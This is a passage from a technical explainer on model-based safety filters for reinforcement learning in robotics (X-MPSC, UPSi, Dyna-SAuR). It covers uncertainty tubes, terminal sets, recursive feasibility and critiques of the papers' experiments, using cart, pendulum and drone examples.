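To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the filter moves the centre with the model's mean prediction. It then linearizes that prediction, which means replacing it near the centre with a straight-line approximation. Let A be the matrix of slopes with respect to the state and B the matrix of slopes with respect to the action. A small deviation from the plan is then multiplied by

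F = A + BK,

which plays the part of the growth factor. Multiplying every point of an ellipsoid by F gives another ellipsoid, possibly stretched and rotated, with the matrix FPFᵀ.

Next the filter adds the new noise, which lies in an ellipsoid with some matrix W. The set of all possible sums is usually not an ellipsoid, so the filter encloses it in a slightly larger one:

next P = (1 + 1/β) FPFᵀ + (1 + β) W,

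with β = √(trace of FPFᵀ / trace of W).

To see why this is large enough, let a and w be the half-widths of the two ellipsoids in any given direction. The true sum has half-width a + w, whose square is a² + 2aw + w². The formula gives a squared half-width of a² + w² + a²/β + βw². This exceeds the true value by (a/√β − w√β)², which is never negative, so any positive β is valid. The formula uses the β that minimizes the trace of the new matrix. With one variable, the difference is zero and the radii add up, as in the worst-case example.

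The enclosure is usually fairly tight. If the transformed ellipsoid is an ellipse with half-axes of 3 and 1, and the noise is a circle of radius 1, their sum extends to 4 and 2 along those axes. The formula gives an ellipse with half-axes of about 4.03 and 2.16. However, this small excess carries over into every later step.

### One tube per member or one tube for all

X-MPSC carries out these steps separately for each ensemble member, so an ensemble of five produces five tubes for the same planned actions. Unlike the particles in PECTS, each tube follows the same member throughout the plan, so if a member predicts weak brakes, its tube shows their effect over the whole plan.

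Gronauer and colleagues assume that the real state always lies inside one of the tubes or between them. A state between the tubes is acceptable because their constraints are flat, so if two states satisfy a constraint, every state on the line between them does too. This would not hold for a pillar in the middle of a room, because one tube might pass to its left and another to its right.

The tubes in X-MPSC are accurate only to first order because they use the slope of the model at the planned state and ignore how the slope changes away from it. Filters that use Gaussian processes have the same problem. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) states that approximate propagation often works in practice but does not guarantee safety. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* instead constructs confidence intervals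 for predicted trajectories, and these intervals are provably accurate if the statistical model is reliable.

UPSi aims for a similar guarantee with an ensemble. It builds a single tube around the fused mean prediction and uses the fused noise variance, multiplied by a constant ε, as the noise ellipsoid. It then adds a bound on the linearization error:

e = (ℓ/2)(r + q)² + ℓ_L √ε √(r² + q²).

Here r is the largest half-width of the tube, and q is the largest correction the rule with K may make within it. The constant ℓ limits how fast the slopes of the dynamics can change. At a distance r from the plan, a straight-line approximation can be wrong by up to ℓr²/2, and the first term extends this to include the corrections. The second term allows for stronger noise elsewhere in the tube than at its centre, and ℓ_L limits how fast the noise level can change. UPSi treats the error as a ball of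 radius e and adds it to the ellipsoid with the same enclosure formula.

This term matters little while the tube is narrow, but it grows with the square of the width. Suppose the one-variable system also has a curved term, so that

next state = 1.1 × state + 0.1 × state² + action + noise.

The slope changes by 0.2 per unit, so ℓ = 0.2. For a plan that stays at zero, the extra error is 0.001 when the radius is 0.1, but 0.1 when the radius is 1, which is as large as the noise. After ten steps without corrections, the worst-case radius is about 2.58, compared with 1.59 for the straight-line system. With K = −0.3, it is only 0.59, compared with 0.45 for the straight-line system, although the tube would no longer level off in a longer plan. Planned corrections therefore narrow the tube both directly and by reducing the linearization error, which is smaller in a narrower tube.

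Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that this tube contains every state the real system can reach. The proof requires that the noise be bounded and not underestimated, and that the fused mean have negligible bias throughout the tube. The filter must therefore also keep the entire tube inside the certain set.

Unlike X-MPSC's separate tubes, UPSi's tube doesn't widen when the ensemble members disagree. The certain set only limits the disagreement, and the remaining disagreement can add up over several steps. Suppose the fused mean is wrong in the same direction at every step by 65% of the noise's standard deviation, the typical disagreement that a threshold of 0.7 allows. The one-variable system with a factor of 1.1 then drifts by about 1.04 in ten steps, which is two of the tube's standard deviations before any noise. The certain set alone allows this drift, which the assumption of negligible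 bias rules out.

The formulas and the proof also differ slightly. The main formula for F averages the members' slopes equally, whereas the fused mean gives more weight to members with a smaller predicted variance. Suppose two members agree on the next state but have slopes of 1.0 and 1.2 and variances of 0.04 and 0.01. The equal average is 1.1, but the slope of the fused mean is about 1.16. The supplement defines F with the slope of the fused mean, which is the better choice. The difference disappears if the members predict the same variance.

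### The check on a cart with a pole

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the full tube on a simulated cart with a pole. They trained five networks on 30,000 simulated runs, enough to make the model highly accurate. The noise was Gaussian, cut off at the 99% level to bound it, and became slightly stronger as the pole tilted. The plan started from one chosen state and set all planned actions to zero, with a correction rule to limit deviations.

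They then simulated the real system 100,000 times from the same state, with the same corrections. The predicted tube contained the trajectories at every step.

For this test, the researchers assumed that they knew ε, ℓ and ℓ_L and that the model stayed inside the certain set. In a simulator, the noise settings give ε and ℓ_L directly. On a real machine, an engineer would have to estimate all three constants, and an underestimate would make the tube too narrow. The result therefore shows that the propagation works for one starting state and one sequence of actions when its inputs are right.

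Random simulations are also a weak test of a worst-case bound, because random noise almost never pushes in the worst direction at every step. In the one-variable example, if the noise is spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the worst-case radius of 1.59 is more than five standard deviations from the plan. If none of 100,000 runs leaves the tube, the chance that a random run leaves it is very probably below 0.003%, but the tube could still be noticeably smaller than the true worst case. A search for the most damaging noise sequence would test the bound more directly.

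### The simpler Gaussian tube

For the reinforcement learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues replaced this tube with a simpler one. It follows the variance, as in the first calculation above:

next Q = FQFᵀ + fused noise variance.

The filter multiplies Q by ε to get the ellipsoid for each step. This version doesn't need ℓ or ℓ_L, takes less computation and restricts exploration less. It leaves out the linearization error, so the proof no longer applies, but it also matched the simulated trajectories well in the cart test.

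The experiments also used no planned corrections (K = 0), with plans of 9 to 15 steps. Over that many steps, an unstable system can make the tube several times wider, such as 0.52 instead of 0.17. Frauenknecht and colleagues recommend corrections for long plans but did not find them necessary in their tasks.

### How much of the noise an ellipsoid covers

A covariance matrix describes how far the noise typically spreads, but it doesn't mark a boundary. If it is used directly as the matrix of an ellipsoid, the ellipsoid's half-width is one standard deviation in every direction. With one variable, a Gaussian falls within that range 68% of the time, but the share drops quickly as variables are added, because each one adds to the total error that can put the state outside the ellipsoid. To cover a chosen share, the filter must multiply the covariance by a factor from the chi-squared distribution,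 which describes the sum of squared Gaussian errors. This factor is the ε in UPSi's Gaussian tube.

X-MPSC appears to leave this factor out. Gronauer and colleagues insert the predicted covariance directly into the propagation formula, and neither the main text nor the appendix mentions scaling it. The table shows the consequences for different numbers of state variables. The five-step column assumes equal noise at every step and a growth factor of 1.

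| State variables | Covered after one step | Covered after five steps | Half-width needed to cover 95% after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 97% | 1.96 standard deviations |
| 2 (pendulum) | 39% | 92% | 2.45 |
| 4 (cart with pole) | 9% | 71% | 3.08 |
| 8 (robot arm) | 0.18% | 24% | 3.94 |
| 12 (drone) | 0.0014% | 4% | 4.59 |

Coverage improves at later steps of the plan because the enclosure formula adds radii, as if the noise always pushed the same way, while real noise partly cancels. After five steps, the ellipsoid's half-width is five times the one-step standard deviation of the noise, but the real spread is only √5, or about 2.2, times that standard deviation. The margin is smallest at the first step, which tests the proposed action itself.

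The figures for many variables overstate the danger of breaking a constraint. The drone in these experiments has to limit only its body angles, so an unexpected sideways speed can put the state outside the ellipsoid without breaking a constraint at that step. For a single flat limit, only the ellipsoid's half-width perpendicular to the limit matters. If a plan comes as close to the limit as one standard deviation allows, noise pushes the state past it about 16% of the time at the first step and about 1% at the fifth. A 16% risk is still far too high for a safety filter, although requiring all five members' tubes to satisfy the limit adds some margin. The missing factor may therefore have contributed to the failures that Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute to model exploitation. Multiplying the covariance by ε before the first step would correct the omission.

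The coverage of the whole state can be a misleading measure of how cautious UPSi's settings are. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest a high level such as 99%, but their search for good settings led to 70% for the pendulum, 95% for the cart with a pole and 40% for the drone. The drone has the lowest coverage but the widest range relative to the predicted spread, because 40% coverage of 12 variables requires a half-width of about 3.2 standard deviations in every direction, while 70% coverage of two variables requires only about 1.6. If the predicted spread is correct, a plan whose predicted range just touches a single flat limit has about a 0.07% chance of breaking it at a given step for the drone, 0.1% for the cart and 6% for the pendulum.

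## Planning a route back to safety before allowing an action

A planning filter allows an action only if further actions could bring the machine, without breaking a constraint, into a small region where a backup controller keeps it safe. The backup controller can be very crude.

Control engineers call the region the terminal set because every plan has to end in it. With a horizon of N steps, the filter solves this problem at every time step:

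minimize (first planned action − proposed action)²

over all sequences of N actions that meet four conditions:

1. The plan starts at the measured state and follows the model's predictions.
2. At every step, the whole range of predicted states satisfies the constraints.
3. Every planned action stays within the machine's limits, with room for corrections.
4. The last range of predicted states lies inside the terminal set.

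The ranges are the tubes from the previous section. As in model predictive control, the machine carries out only the first action before the filter plans again. The later actions don't appear in the objective, so they only have to bring the machine to the terminal set.

### How the terminal set replaces a barrier function

For the cart, the simplest terminal set contains every state in which the cart stands still and has not passed the wall. The backup controller keeps the brakes on. The engineer doesn't need a formula for the stopping distance, because every plan has to include the stop.

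Suppose the cart is 1.2 m from the wall at 2 m/s and the controller proposes accelerating. With a horizon of 11 steps, the filter can plan to coast for one step and then brake fully for ten, which stops the cart exactly at the wall. It therefore replaces the acceleration with coasting, the same action that the barrier h = d − v²/4 selected in the first section.

With a horizon of 10 steps, the filter has to brake immediately, even if the wall is 100 m away, because stopping from 2 m/s takes all 10 steps. A horizon of N steps allows speeds of up to 0.2N m/s. A horizon that is too short makes the filter overcautious but not unsafe.

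The filter is unsafe without the terminal set. A cart 0.8 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s can no longer stop in time. But five steps of full braking would bring the cart to 0.05 m from the wall at 1 m/s. This plan satisfies the constraint at every step, so a filter with a five-step horizon and no terminal set would accept it.

The states from which a plan exists serve the same purpose as the states where a barrier function is non-negative. Schoellig and colleagues call this region implicit because nobody computes it in advance and the filter only tests whether the current state belongs to it. A larger terminal set allows shorter plans. If the engineer already had the cart's perfect barrier, the terminal set could contain every state with h ≥ 0. One step of planning would then be enough, and the planning filter would be identical to the one-step filter with κ = 0.

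A related method, model predictive shielding, simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. It allows an action if the backup policy could keep the machine safe starting from the resulting state, and otherwise applies the backup policy. This is simpler, but it blocks an action when the backup policy would fail afterward, even if another sequence of actions would succeed.

### Why the previous plan remains a fallback

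A planning filter has to find a plan at every step, whatever the controller proposed before. Assume for now that the model is exact, so each range of predicted states is a single state. Suppose the filter has found a plan with actions a₀ to a_{N−1} that takes the machine through states s₁ to s_N, and s_N is in the terminal set. The machine carries out a₀ and arrives at s₁.

The filter can now build a new plan from the old one by dropping a₀, keeping a₁ to a_{N−1} and adding one action from the backup controller at the end. The kept actions lead through s₂ to s_N, states that already satisfied the constraints in the old plan. The added action starts from s_N, and the backup controller keeps the machine inside the terminal set. The new plan therefore has N actions and meets all four conditions.

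So if a plan exists at one step, another exists at the next. For the cart, the plan to coast once and brake ten times becomes a plan to brake ten times and then hold the brakes for one step. By induction, a filter that has a plan at the start of a run has one at every later step, a property control theorists call recursive feasibility. The constraints also always hold, because every state the machine reaches was part of a plan that satisfied them.

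The proof requires the backup controller to keep the machine inside the terminal set, not just keep it safe. Suppose the cart's terminal set contained only states with a speed of exactly 0.4 m/s and a distance of at least 0.04 m, and the backup controller applied full braking. The cart needs 0.04 m to stop from that speed, so every state in the set is safe. But one step of braking takes the cart out of the set, so the filter can't always extend the old plan by another step.

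The linear filter that Wabersich and Zeilinger published in 2018 can also use terminal sets like this one. When the optimizer finds no new plan, the filter carries out the rest of the old plan and then switches to the backup controller, until a new plan becomes available. Their nonlinear version from the same year first tries a plan of N − 1 steps, then N − 2, and so on. With an exact model, the rest of the old plan always solves the shorter problem, but the optimizer may find a solution closer to the controller's proposal.

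### Where the proof needs an accurate model

The proof assumes that the machine arrives at s₁, as the model predicts. If the machine arrives somewhere else, the rest of the old plan starts from the wrong state.

The proof fails almost immediately with the worn brakes from the first section, which deliver 1.8 m/s² instead of the 2 m/s² the model assumes. After coasting, the cart is 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, and the filter plans to brake fully. The model predicts that one step later the cart will be 0.81 m from the wall at 1.8 m/s, with just enough room to stop. The real cart is 0.809 m away at 1.82 m/s, and would need 0.828 m to stop even with the braking the model assumes. The optimizer finds no plan, and if the filter falls back on the old plan, the cart hits the wall at about 0.6 m/s.

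A filter can tolerate small errors if its plans leave room for them. Wabersich and Zeilinger's nonlinear filter makes the constraints stricter at later steps of the plan. The fifth step of one plan becomes the fourth step of the next, where the limit is slightly looser. The difference between the two limits absorbs the model error from the step in between. With their settings for a simulated pendulum and a 20-step plan, this tightens the limits that define the terminal set by about 38%.

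They prove that for any such tightening, the filter keeps the system safe with a chosen probability if the model error is small enough and some controller can correct small deviations from a plan. The theorem gives no formula for how small the error has to be. They suggest lowering the permitted error until a large number of simulated runs all succeed.

For the old plan to remain usable, filters that use tubes also need every range in the new tube, which starts again from the measured state, to lie inside the corresponding range of the old one. This is plausible because the old tube has had one more step to widen, but it may fail if the noise is stronger or deviations grow faster in the slightly different states that the corrected plan passes through.

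Frauenknecht and colleagues' proof for UPSi assumes that the new tube is no wider than the old one. This is not quite enough, because a narrower range can extend beyond a wider one if its centre has moved. For example, a range with a radius of 0.5 centred at 0.9 extends to 1.4, while a range with a radius of 1 centred at zero extends only to 1. The proof needs the stronger assumption that the new ranges lie inside the old ones. The proof also assumes that the backup controller stops the tube from widening further in the terminal set.

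Gronauer and colleagues give an informal version of the induction argument for X-MPSC. It relies on the assumption that the tubes contain the real state. They call this assumption very strong because a learned model is accurate only where it has data.

### X-MPSC: one plan for five networks

X-MPSC, published in 2024, searches for a single sequence of actions that meets the four conditions for the tubes of all five networks.

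The filter needs some data before the reinforcement learning controller can start. Gronauer and colleagues collected 8,000 samples per task with a simple backup controller, which would take less than three minutes on a machine that takes 50 measurements a second. The robot arm's backup controller, for example, holds the hand close to the base. The first terminal set is the region spanned by the starting states in this data, and it grows during training.

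They tested the filter on four simulated tasks:

| Task | State variables | Goal | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Swing up from hanging to upright | Overshoot the top by at most 15° |
| Cart with pole | 4 | Balance the pole with the cart at the centre | Pole within 12° of vertical, cart within 2.4 of the centre |
| Two-link arm | 8 | Move the hand to a target | Both hand coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5 |
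| Drone | 12 | Take off and hover at a height of 1 m | Limited body angle |

The proposed actions came from a controller trained with MBPO (model-based policy optimization), an algorithm that learns partly from transitions predicted by the ensemble. An episode ended as soon as the system broke a state constraint, so the number of violations equals the number of failed episodes.

Without any physics equations, X-MPSC had significantly fewer violations than five competing algorithms, except on the drone, where Safety Layer did about as well. Safety Layer also corrects individual actions, but it uses a learned linear model of the cost instead of a plan. Lag-TRPO earned the highest rewards, slightly more than X-MPSC on the cart and the drone and considerably more on the pendulum and the arm. Gronauer and colleagues plot the violations as curves and give no totals.

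The comparison is reasonably fair to the competitors. Each algorithm ran with the best settings from a coarse search, and the results are averages over five random seeds. Safety Layer and another competitor, SQRL, also had initial data, which deliberately included violations. X-MPSC needed only safe data, which is an advantage on an expensive robot.

Adding a rough physics model reduced violations about tenfold. The model consisted of equations of motion with parameters that were off by 20%, and each network learned a correction to them. Violations fell to zero on the pendulum and almost to zero on the drone, without any loss of reward. Since the planning method stayed the same, prediction errors probably caused most of the earlier violations. Even inaccurate equations have roughly the right form in regions without data, where a network alone can predict almost anything. But this remedy isn't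 available for machines whose equations nobody can write down, which are the ones that most need a learned model.

The optimizer failed to find a plan at 0 to 2% of time steps on most tasks. At 50 steps a second, 2% is one failure per second on average. In the worst case on the two-link arm, it failed at about 39% of steps. Gronauer and colleagues attribute the failures to diverging predictions and wide tubes, and note that one failure can lead to a series of them.

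The plans were also very short. For the drone, the researchers tried horizons of four and five steps, which at 50 steps a second last at most a tenth of a second. The drone could therefore leave the terminal set only for places from which it could return in that time. How far it could eventually explore depended almost entirely on how much the terminal set grew.

### Ensemble size, horizon and delay

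Gronauer and colleagues also varied four settings on the pendulum task: the ensemble size (one, three or five networks), the horizon (five, seven or nine steps), the delay before newly visited states could enter the terminal set (three values), and whether the physics model was used. They ran each of the 54 configurations five times. The effect of each value is the average over all configurations that share it.

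Larger ensembles led to fewer violations, as expected when any single network can block a plan. The physics model again reduced violations about tenfold on average. A longer delay also reduced violations but lowered rewards.

Longer planning horizons in X-MPSC sped up learning but increased violations. If the model were exact, a longer horizon would only let it approve more harmless actions. With a learned model, a longer horizon also lets the machine move further from the terminal set, into regions with less data, and gives prediction errors more steps to grow.

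The settings could interact in ways that don't show up in the averages. For example, a long horizon may do little harm with the physics model but a lot without it. The pendulum is also the smallest of the four tasks, so the results may not carry over to the arm or the drone.

### UPSi: plans that stay where the model is reliable

UPSi uses a single tube and adds a fifth condition to the planning problem that every state and action in the tube must be in the certain set, where the ensemble members largely agree. This condition is meant to prevent model exploitation, a particular danger for a planning filter because the optimizer searches through so many plans.

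Suppose the controller proposes a dangerous action, and all 100 manoeuvres that could follow it would end in a crash. The ensemble has no data on any of them, and each of its five networks has a 50% chance of wrongly predicting that a given manoeuvre succeeds. If their errors are independent, all five networks will predict success for about three of the 100 manoeuvres. The optimizer has to find only one of these, so the filter passes the dangerous action. More networks would help, and so would a test that rejects unfamiliar manoeuvres.

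The certain set provides that test. If the networks have no data on a manoeuvre, their predictions of where the machine will stop usually differ widely. UPSi rejects the plan because of this spread, even if every network predicts a safe stop.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's 2018 nonlinear filter already had a similar condition. For the pendulum, the standard deviations of the two predicted state variables had to sum to at most 0.02 at every planned step. This is an absolute limit, unlike a threshold on G. The controller learned to swing the pendulum up within eight episodes, or about 30 seconds, without breaking a constraint. However, their model was a regression with a few polynomial terms, which is much easier to keep accurate than a neural network.

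Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, use the same idea without planning while the machine runs. They train a filter in simulated runs of the ensemble and count leaving the certain set as a failure, like breaking a constraint. On a cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot, their method had at least 100 times fewer failures in training than established methods.

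### UPSi against X-MPSC

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared UPSi with X-MPSC on the pendulum, the cart with a pole and the drone, using eight random seeds per method. Both filters worked with controllers trained by MBPO. UPSi had fewer violations during training on all three tasks, with the larger improvements on the cart and the drone. Its rewards were about the same as those of X-MPSC and of two algorithms without a filter. The violations again appear only as curves, but the supplement gives figures for how the two filters behaved:

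| | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPSi: training steps without a plan | 11 (0.04%) | 382 (0.75%) | 430 (0.42%) |
| X-MPSC: training steps without a plan | 142 (0.56%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 664 (0.65%) |
| UPSi: share of actions changed in evaluation | 10.9–52.3% | 46.4–95.8% | 80.9–100% |
| X-MPSC: share of actions changed in evaluation | 0–49.9% | 0–79.9% | 0–38.6% |

UPSi failed less often, even though an extra condition normally makes plans harder to find. A possible reason, suggested by the induction proof, is that if the filter keeps the machine where predictions are accurate, the next measured state is close to the planned one, so the rest of the old plan still works. X-MPSC may accept a plan based on a wrong prediction and then be unable to continue it one step later.

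However, the failure rates may not measure quite the same thing. UPSi's optimizer can relax the constraints at a high penalty, so it can return a plan that slightly violates them. X-MPSC relaxes its constraints only after a series of failures. The two filters also use different solvers, and a solver can fail even when a plan exists.

UPSi changed far more actions, including at least four out of five on the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues point out that these changes can be tiny, so the resulting behaviour may still be close to what the controller's original actions would produce. The similar rewards support this. But a filter that changes almost every action is far from the ideal of leaving harmless actions alone, and the trained controller probably wouldn't be safe without it.

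The researchers attribute X-MPSC's worse results to model exploitation. This is plausible, especially because the gap was larger on the systems with more state variables, which have more unfamiliar states for an optimizer to exploit. But the filters differ in several other ways. UPSi multiplies the predicted noise by a safety factor that X-MPSC appears to lack, and it plans 9 to 15 steps ahead.

The settings also favoured UPSi, because the researchers tuned UPSi on these tasks but took X-MPSC's settings from the 2024 paper, where the tasks were somewhat different. In the new version, for example, the pole may tilt by 24° instead of 12°, and the cart has to move 1 m to the right. The researchers don't report a test of UPSi with and without the certain-set condition, which would show how much that condition contributes.

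### When the optimizer finds no plan

When the optimizer fails, the published filters all begin with what remains of the old plan, but they do different things when it runs out:

| Filter | While the old plan lasts | After it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Wabersich and Zeilinger, linear | Next planned action, with a correction | Backup controller |
| Wabersich and Zeilinger, nonlinear | A new plan with a shorter horizon | Backup controller |
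| X-MPSC | Next planned action, with a correction | A new plan with relaxed constraints |
| UPSi | Next planned action | The controller's proposal, unchecked |

Using the old plan preserves the guarantee if the real state is still inside the old tube and the backup controller works throughout the terminal set. This is the case when the solver fails to find a plan that exists, which can easily happen because the optimization problem isn't convex with a neural network model.

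If the optimizer fails because the model is wrong, the old plan is unreliable too, because it depends on the same model's predictions. Recursive feasibility ensures that a plan exists when all the assumptions hold, so a failure not caused by the solver means that some assumption is false. In the UPSi experiments, the old plan also ran without corrections, so the machine could drift further from it at each step.

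When UPSi's optimizer can't find a new plan, the drone follows the old one. With a nine-step horizon, it can do this for up to eight steps. If the optimizer still finds nothing by then, the drone carries out whatever the controller proposes, with no protection. The same happens if the optimizer fails at the first step, when there is no old plan. Frauenknecht and colleagues don't use the backup controller once the old plan runs out because it may not work everywhere in the terminal set, which has grown during training. Even outside its proven region, the backup controller might be a better choice than an untrained policy, but they don't compare the two.

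X-MPSC relaxes its constraints after N failures in a row, allowing violations but penalizing them heavily, like the slack in a one-step filter. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough penalty proportional to the violation doesn't change the solution if the original constraints can be met. X-MPSC and UPSi solve non-convex problems, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. UPSi, which allows slack from the start, could therefore accept a small violation even when a plan without one exists.

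Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out in *Predictive control barrier functions* that relaxed constraints also don't ensure that the machine returns to safety. Suppose a gust pushes a robot 10 cm into a forbidden zone, and the only way out is through a place where it would be 30 cm inside for five steps. Over a ten-step plan, the violations total about 100 cm if the robot stays put and at least 150 cm if it leaves. An optimizer that minimizes this total keeps the robot where it is, and it can make the same choice at every later step.

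They solve this with two changes to the relaxed problem. First, they use a barrier function for a small terminal region to penalize the plan's final state much more heavily. For the robot, staying in the forbidden zone then carries a larger penalty than leaving it. Second, they tighten the constraints at later steps, as in their earlier filter. When the filter reuses the old plan one step later, each remaining state moves to an earlier step with a looser limit, so its violation is smaller.

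The filter first calculates the smallest violations it has to allow, then looks for the action closest to the controller's proposal within those limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the minimum total violation decreases at every step until a plan without violations exists. This total is a barrier function with the sign reversed, since it is zero where such a plan exists and positive elsewhere. They demonstrate the recovery on a linear system with two state variables and on a simulated vehicle.

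Such a recovery is useful for limits on temperature or speed, where a short violation does little damage, but it doesn't help a cart that has already hit the wall. The proof also assumes an exact model during the recovery. An ensemble may be least accurate then, because a machine outside its constraints is probably in states that the training data doesn't cover.

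## Training the controller while the filter acts

What the training data covers depends partly on the filter, because the machine collects almost all of its data with the filter switched on. X-MPSC and UPSi both start from recordings of a simple initial controller and then repeat the same cycle:

1. Fit the ensemble to all the transitions recorded so far.
2. Train the reinforcement learning controller on these transitions and on short simulated runs of the ensemble.
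3. Run the machine with the filter on.
4. Add the new transitions to the data and enlarge the terminal set.

In X-MPSC, the controller also trains on the initial recordings before its first run. Gronauer and colleagues didn't need a backup controller to record data on the pendulum, because random actions never swing it near its limits.

### How the certified region grows

Training is circular because the filter allows only actions whose results the ensemble can predict, and the ensemble learns only from actions the filter allows. If predictions became useless right at the edge of the data, the controller could never go beyond its initial data.

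The region where the filter lets the controller act can grow during training, because networks usually stay accurate slightly beyond their data. Suppose all the recordings of the cart are at speeds below 1 m/s, but the ensemble members still agree at 1.1 m/s. The filter lets the cart reach that speed, the cart records new transitions there, and after the next fit the members may agree up to 1.2 m/s. The region grows in small steps, and only in directions the controller tries. If nothing in the task rewards driving fast, the ensemble may never get data on how the brakes behave at 3 m/s. The cart also can't reach a second safe region if the only way there leads through states where the ensemble is uncertain.

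The speed at which the region grows also matters. Gronauer and colleagues note that new data should come from places where the model is still uncertain, but the machine must be able to return from them. The cart with a pole was particularly difficult because the upright pole is unstable, so a growing region soon includes states from which the controller can't yet recover. They describe collecting data around such states as an unsolved problem.

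### Growing the terminal set

To enlarge its terminal set, X-MPSC collects every state at which its optimizer found a plan. At the start of each training epoch, it computes the convex hull of these states, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The terminal set is the hull from several epochs earlier, so the ensemble has time to train on new states before plans can end there. On the cart with a pole, training lasted 50 epochs and the delay was 20, so plans had to end in the region of the original starting states for about the first 20 epochs.

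A convex hull also contains states the machine has never visited. This is harmless for the cart in the first section, because its viable states form a convex set. But suppose the last metre before the wall is icy, so the brakes slow the cart at only 0.5 m/s² there and 2 m/s² everywhere else. A cart 1.75 m from the wall at 2 m/s can just stop in time. Under full braking it reaches the ice at 1 m/s, passes the point 0.25 m from the wall at 0.5 m/s, and stops at the wall.

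The filter finds a plan at every state along this path, so the hull includes all of these states. It therefore also includes the state halfway between those at 1.75 m and 0.25 m, where the cart is 1 m from the wall and moving at 1.25 m/s. From there the cart needs 1.56 m to stop, so it hits the wall at 0.75 m/s. A filter with this terminal set would accept a plan that ends in that state.

Gronauer and colleagues assume that the terminal set lies inside the true safe set and that both are convex, which rules out the icy floor. They also call the hull an outer approximation, but a terminal set should be an inner one, because leaving out a safe state only makes the filter stricter.

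Model errors can put unsafe states into the hull even when the true safe set is convex. With worn brakes, the filter found a plan for the cart at 1 m and 2 m/s, although a crash was already unavoidable. X-MPSC would add that state to its collection and never remove it, because the hull can only grow. CRABS also expands its certified region during training, but its search for violations can remove a state again.

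The hull takes longer to compute with more variables, so Gronauer and colleagues constrained only two state variables, such as position and speed. If the terminal set restricts only two variables, a drone's plan might end with the body level while the drone is falling fast.

### Expansion from successful plans

Frauenknecht and colleagues use the plans to expand UPSi's terminal set. If a plan leads safely to the terminal set, so does the rest of the plan from any state in its predicted ranges. UPSi can therefore add all these ranges to the terminal set, including those the machine never reached because the filter planned again. On the icy floor, this would add narrow ranges around the braking path, which passes the 1 m mark at 1 m/s. The irrecoverable state at 1.25 m/s would stay outside if the ranges were narrow enough.

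This expansion is valid only if old plans remain acceptable as the ensemble changes. It therefore relies on UPSi's assumption that the certain set never shrinks, and on noise estimates that only improve.

The result is a union of many ellipsoids, which has no simple formula for an optimizer to use. In the experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore replaced it with a convex approximation:

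1. They stored the states from which UPSi found a plan that nearly satisfied all the constraints.
2. They discarded states close to the point where an episode was cut short.
3. They removed outliers by comparing each state with its ten nearest neighbours.
4. They fitted a convex hull for the pendulum and the cart, and an ellipsoid for the drone.

This approximation is much closer to X-MPSC's method than to UPSi's theory, and it would fail on the icy floor in the same way. The second step is an improvement because it should discard the states just before a crash. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that the approximation gives up some rigour to allow freer exploration, and that engineers need to check by hand whether it is conservative enough.

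### Dyna-SAuR: a filter trained inside the model

Dyna-SAuR, the method by Eisele and colleagues, trains two policies. The control policy proposes actions, and the filter policy decides which actions to allow in the current state. The method needs neither a terminal set nor a plan, and an engineer supplies only a definition of failure and some initial recordings.

Each iteration begins by training an ensemble of seven networks. The filter policy then trains only on runs simulated by the ensemble, until it stops improving at keeping them safe. With the filter fixed, the control policy trains on simulated runs and 40,000 steps in the real environment, which also provide data for the next ensemble. Both policies start from scratch in every iteration so that they don't get stuck in poor solutions from earlier iterations.

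The filter policy's output defines a half-space of allowed actions, which contains every action a with

w·a ≥ b.

The filter sends the machine the allowed action closest to the one the controller proposed. The allowed actions form a half-space, as they do under a linear barrier condition, but here a network learns the half-space directly.

If the network output w and b separately, many different outputs would describe the same half-space, since doubling both numbers changes nothing. Other outputs would allow every possible action or none. Eisele and colleagues instead have the network output a single vector u with a length between 0 and 1. When each component of the action lies between −1 and 1, they compute

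w = u / |u|

b = (2|u| − 1) × (sum of the absolute values of w's components).

The direction of u determines which side of the action space the filter allows, and a longer u blocks more of that space. With one motor, u = 0.75 gives w = 1 and b = 0.5, so the filter allows forces from 0.5 to 1, a quarter of the full range of −1 to 1. With u = −0.25, it allows forces from −1 to 0.5, three quarters of the range.

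Every such half-space contains at least one possible action, so this filter never becomes infeasible. It therefore gives no warning in an irrecoverable state, where it still returns the allowed action closest to the proposed one. A single half-space also can't let a robot pass a pillar on either side while forbidding it to drive straight ahead.

### How the filter policy learns

The filter policy earns a reward of 1 for every simulated step that stays safe and inside the certain set. If the run fails or leaves the certain set, it ends with a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 100, and a run that ends after T steps has a total value of

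(1 − 2 × 0.99ᵀ) / 0.01.

This is −100 for immediate failure, zero for failure after about 69 steps, and close to 100 for a run that lasts indefinitely. Eisele and colleagues prove that its expected value gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure. For example, a value of 90 means that failure takes at least 298 steps on average. In practice a network estimates the value, so the bound is only as reliable as that estimate.

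With this reward alone, a filter that allowed only one safe action would score as well as one that allowed every safe action. The training objective therefore subtracts a multiple of the length of u, which favours less restrictive filters.

The filter must handle any action the control policy proposes, including the bad proposals of an untrained policy. The proposals therefore come from the previous iteration's control policy with added noise in half of the simulated runs, and are pure noise in the other half. Many runs also start from states where the filter has the most to learn. For the cart, 30% start 10 to 50 steps before an earlier failure, where a better filter might still have prevented it. Another 65% start in states from high-reward runs, where an overly strict filter would do the most damage.

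### Results on the cart and the Walker

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks with ten random seeds each:

| | Cart with pole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| State variables and actions | 4 and 1 | 17 and 6 |
| Task | Move the cart to 4.1 | Walk forward on two legs |
| Failure | Cart beyond 4.8 or pole beyond 0.42 radians | Height outside 0.8–1.2 or torso beyond 0.9 radians |
| Initial recordings | 30,000 steps | 4,000,000 steps |
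| Failures during training | At most one per seed | At least 100 times fewer than any competitor |
| Reward | Highest of the three safe methods | About the same as PPO-Lagrangian |

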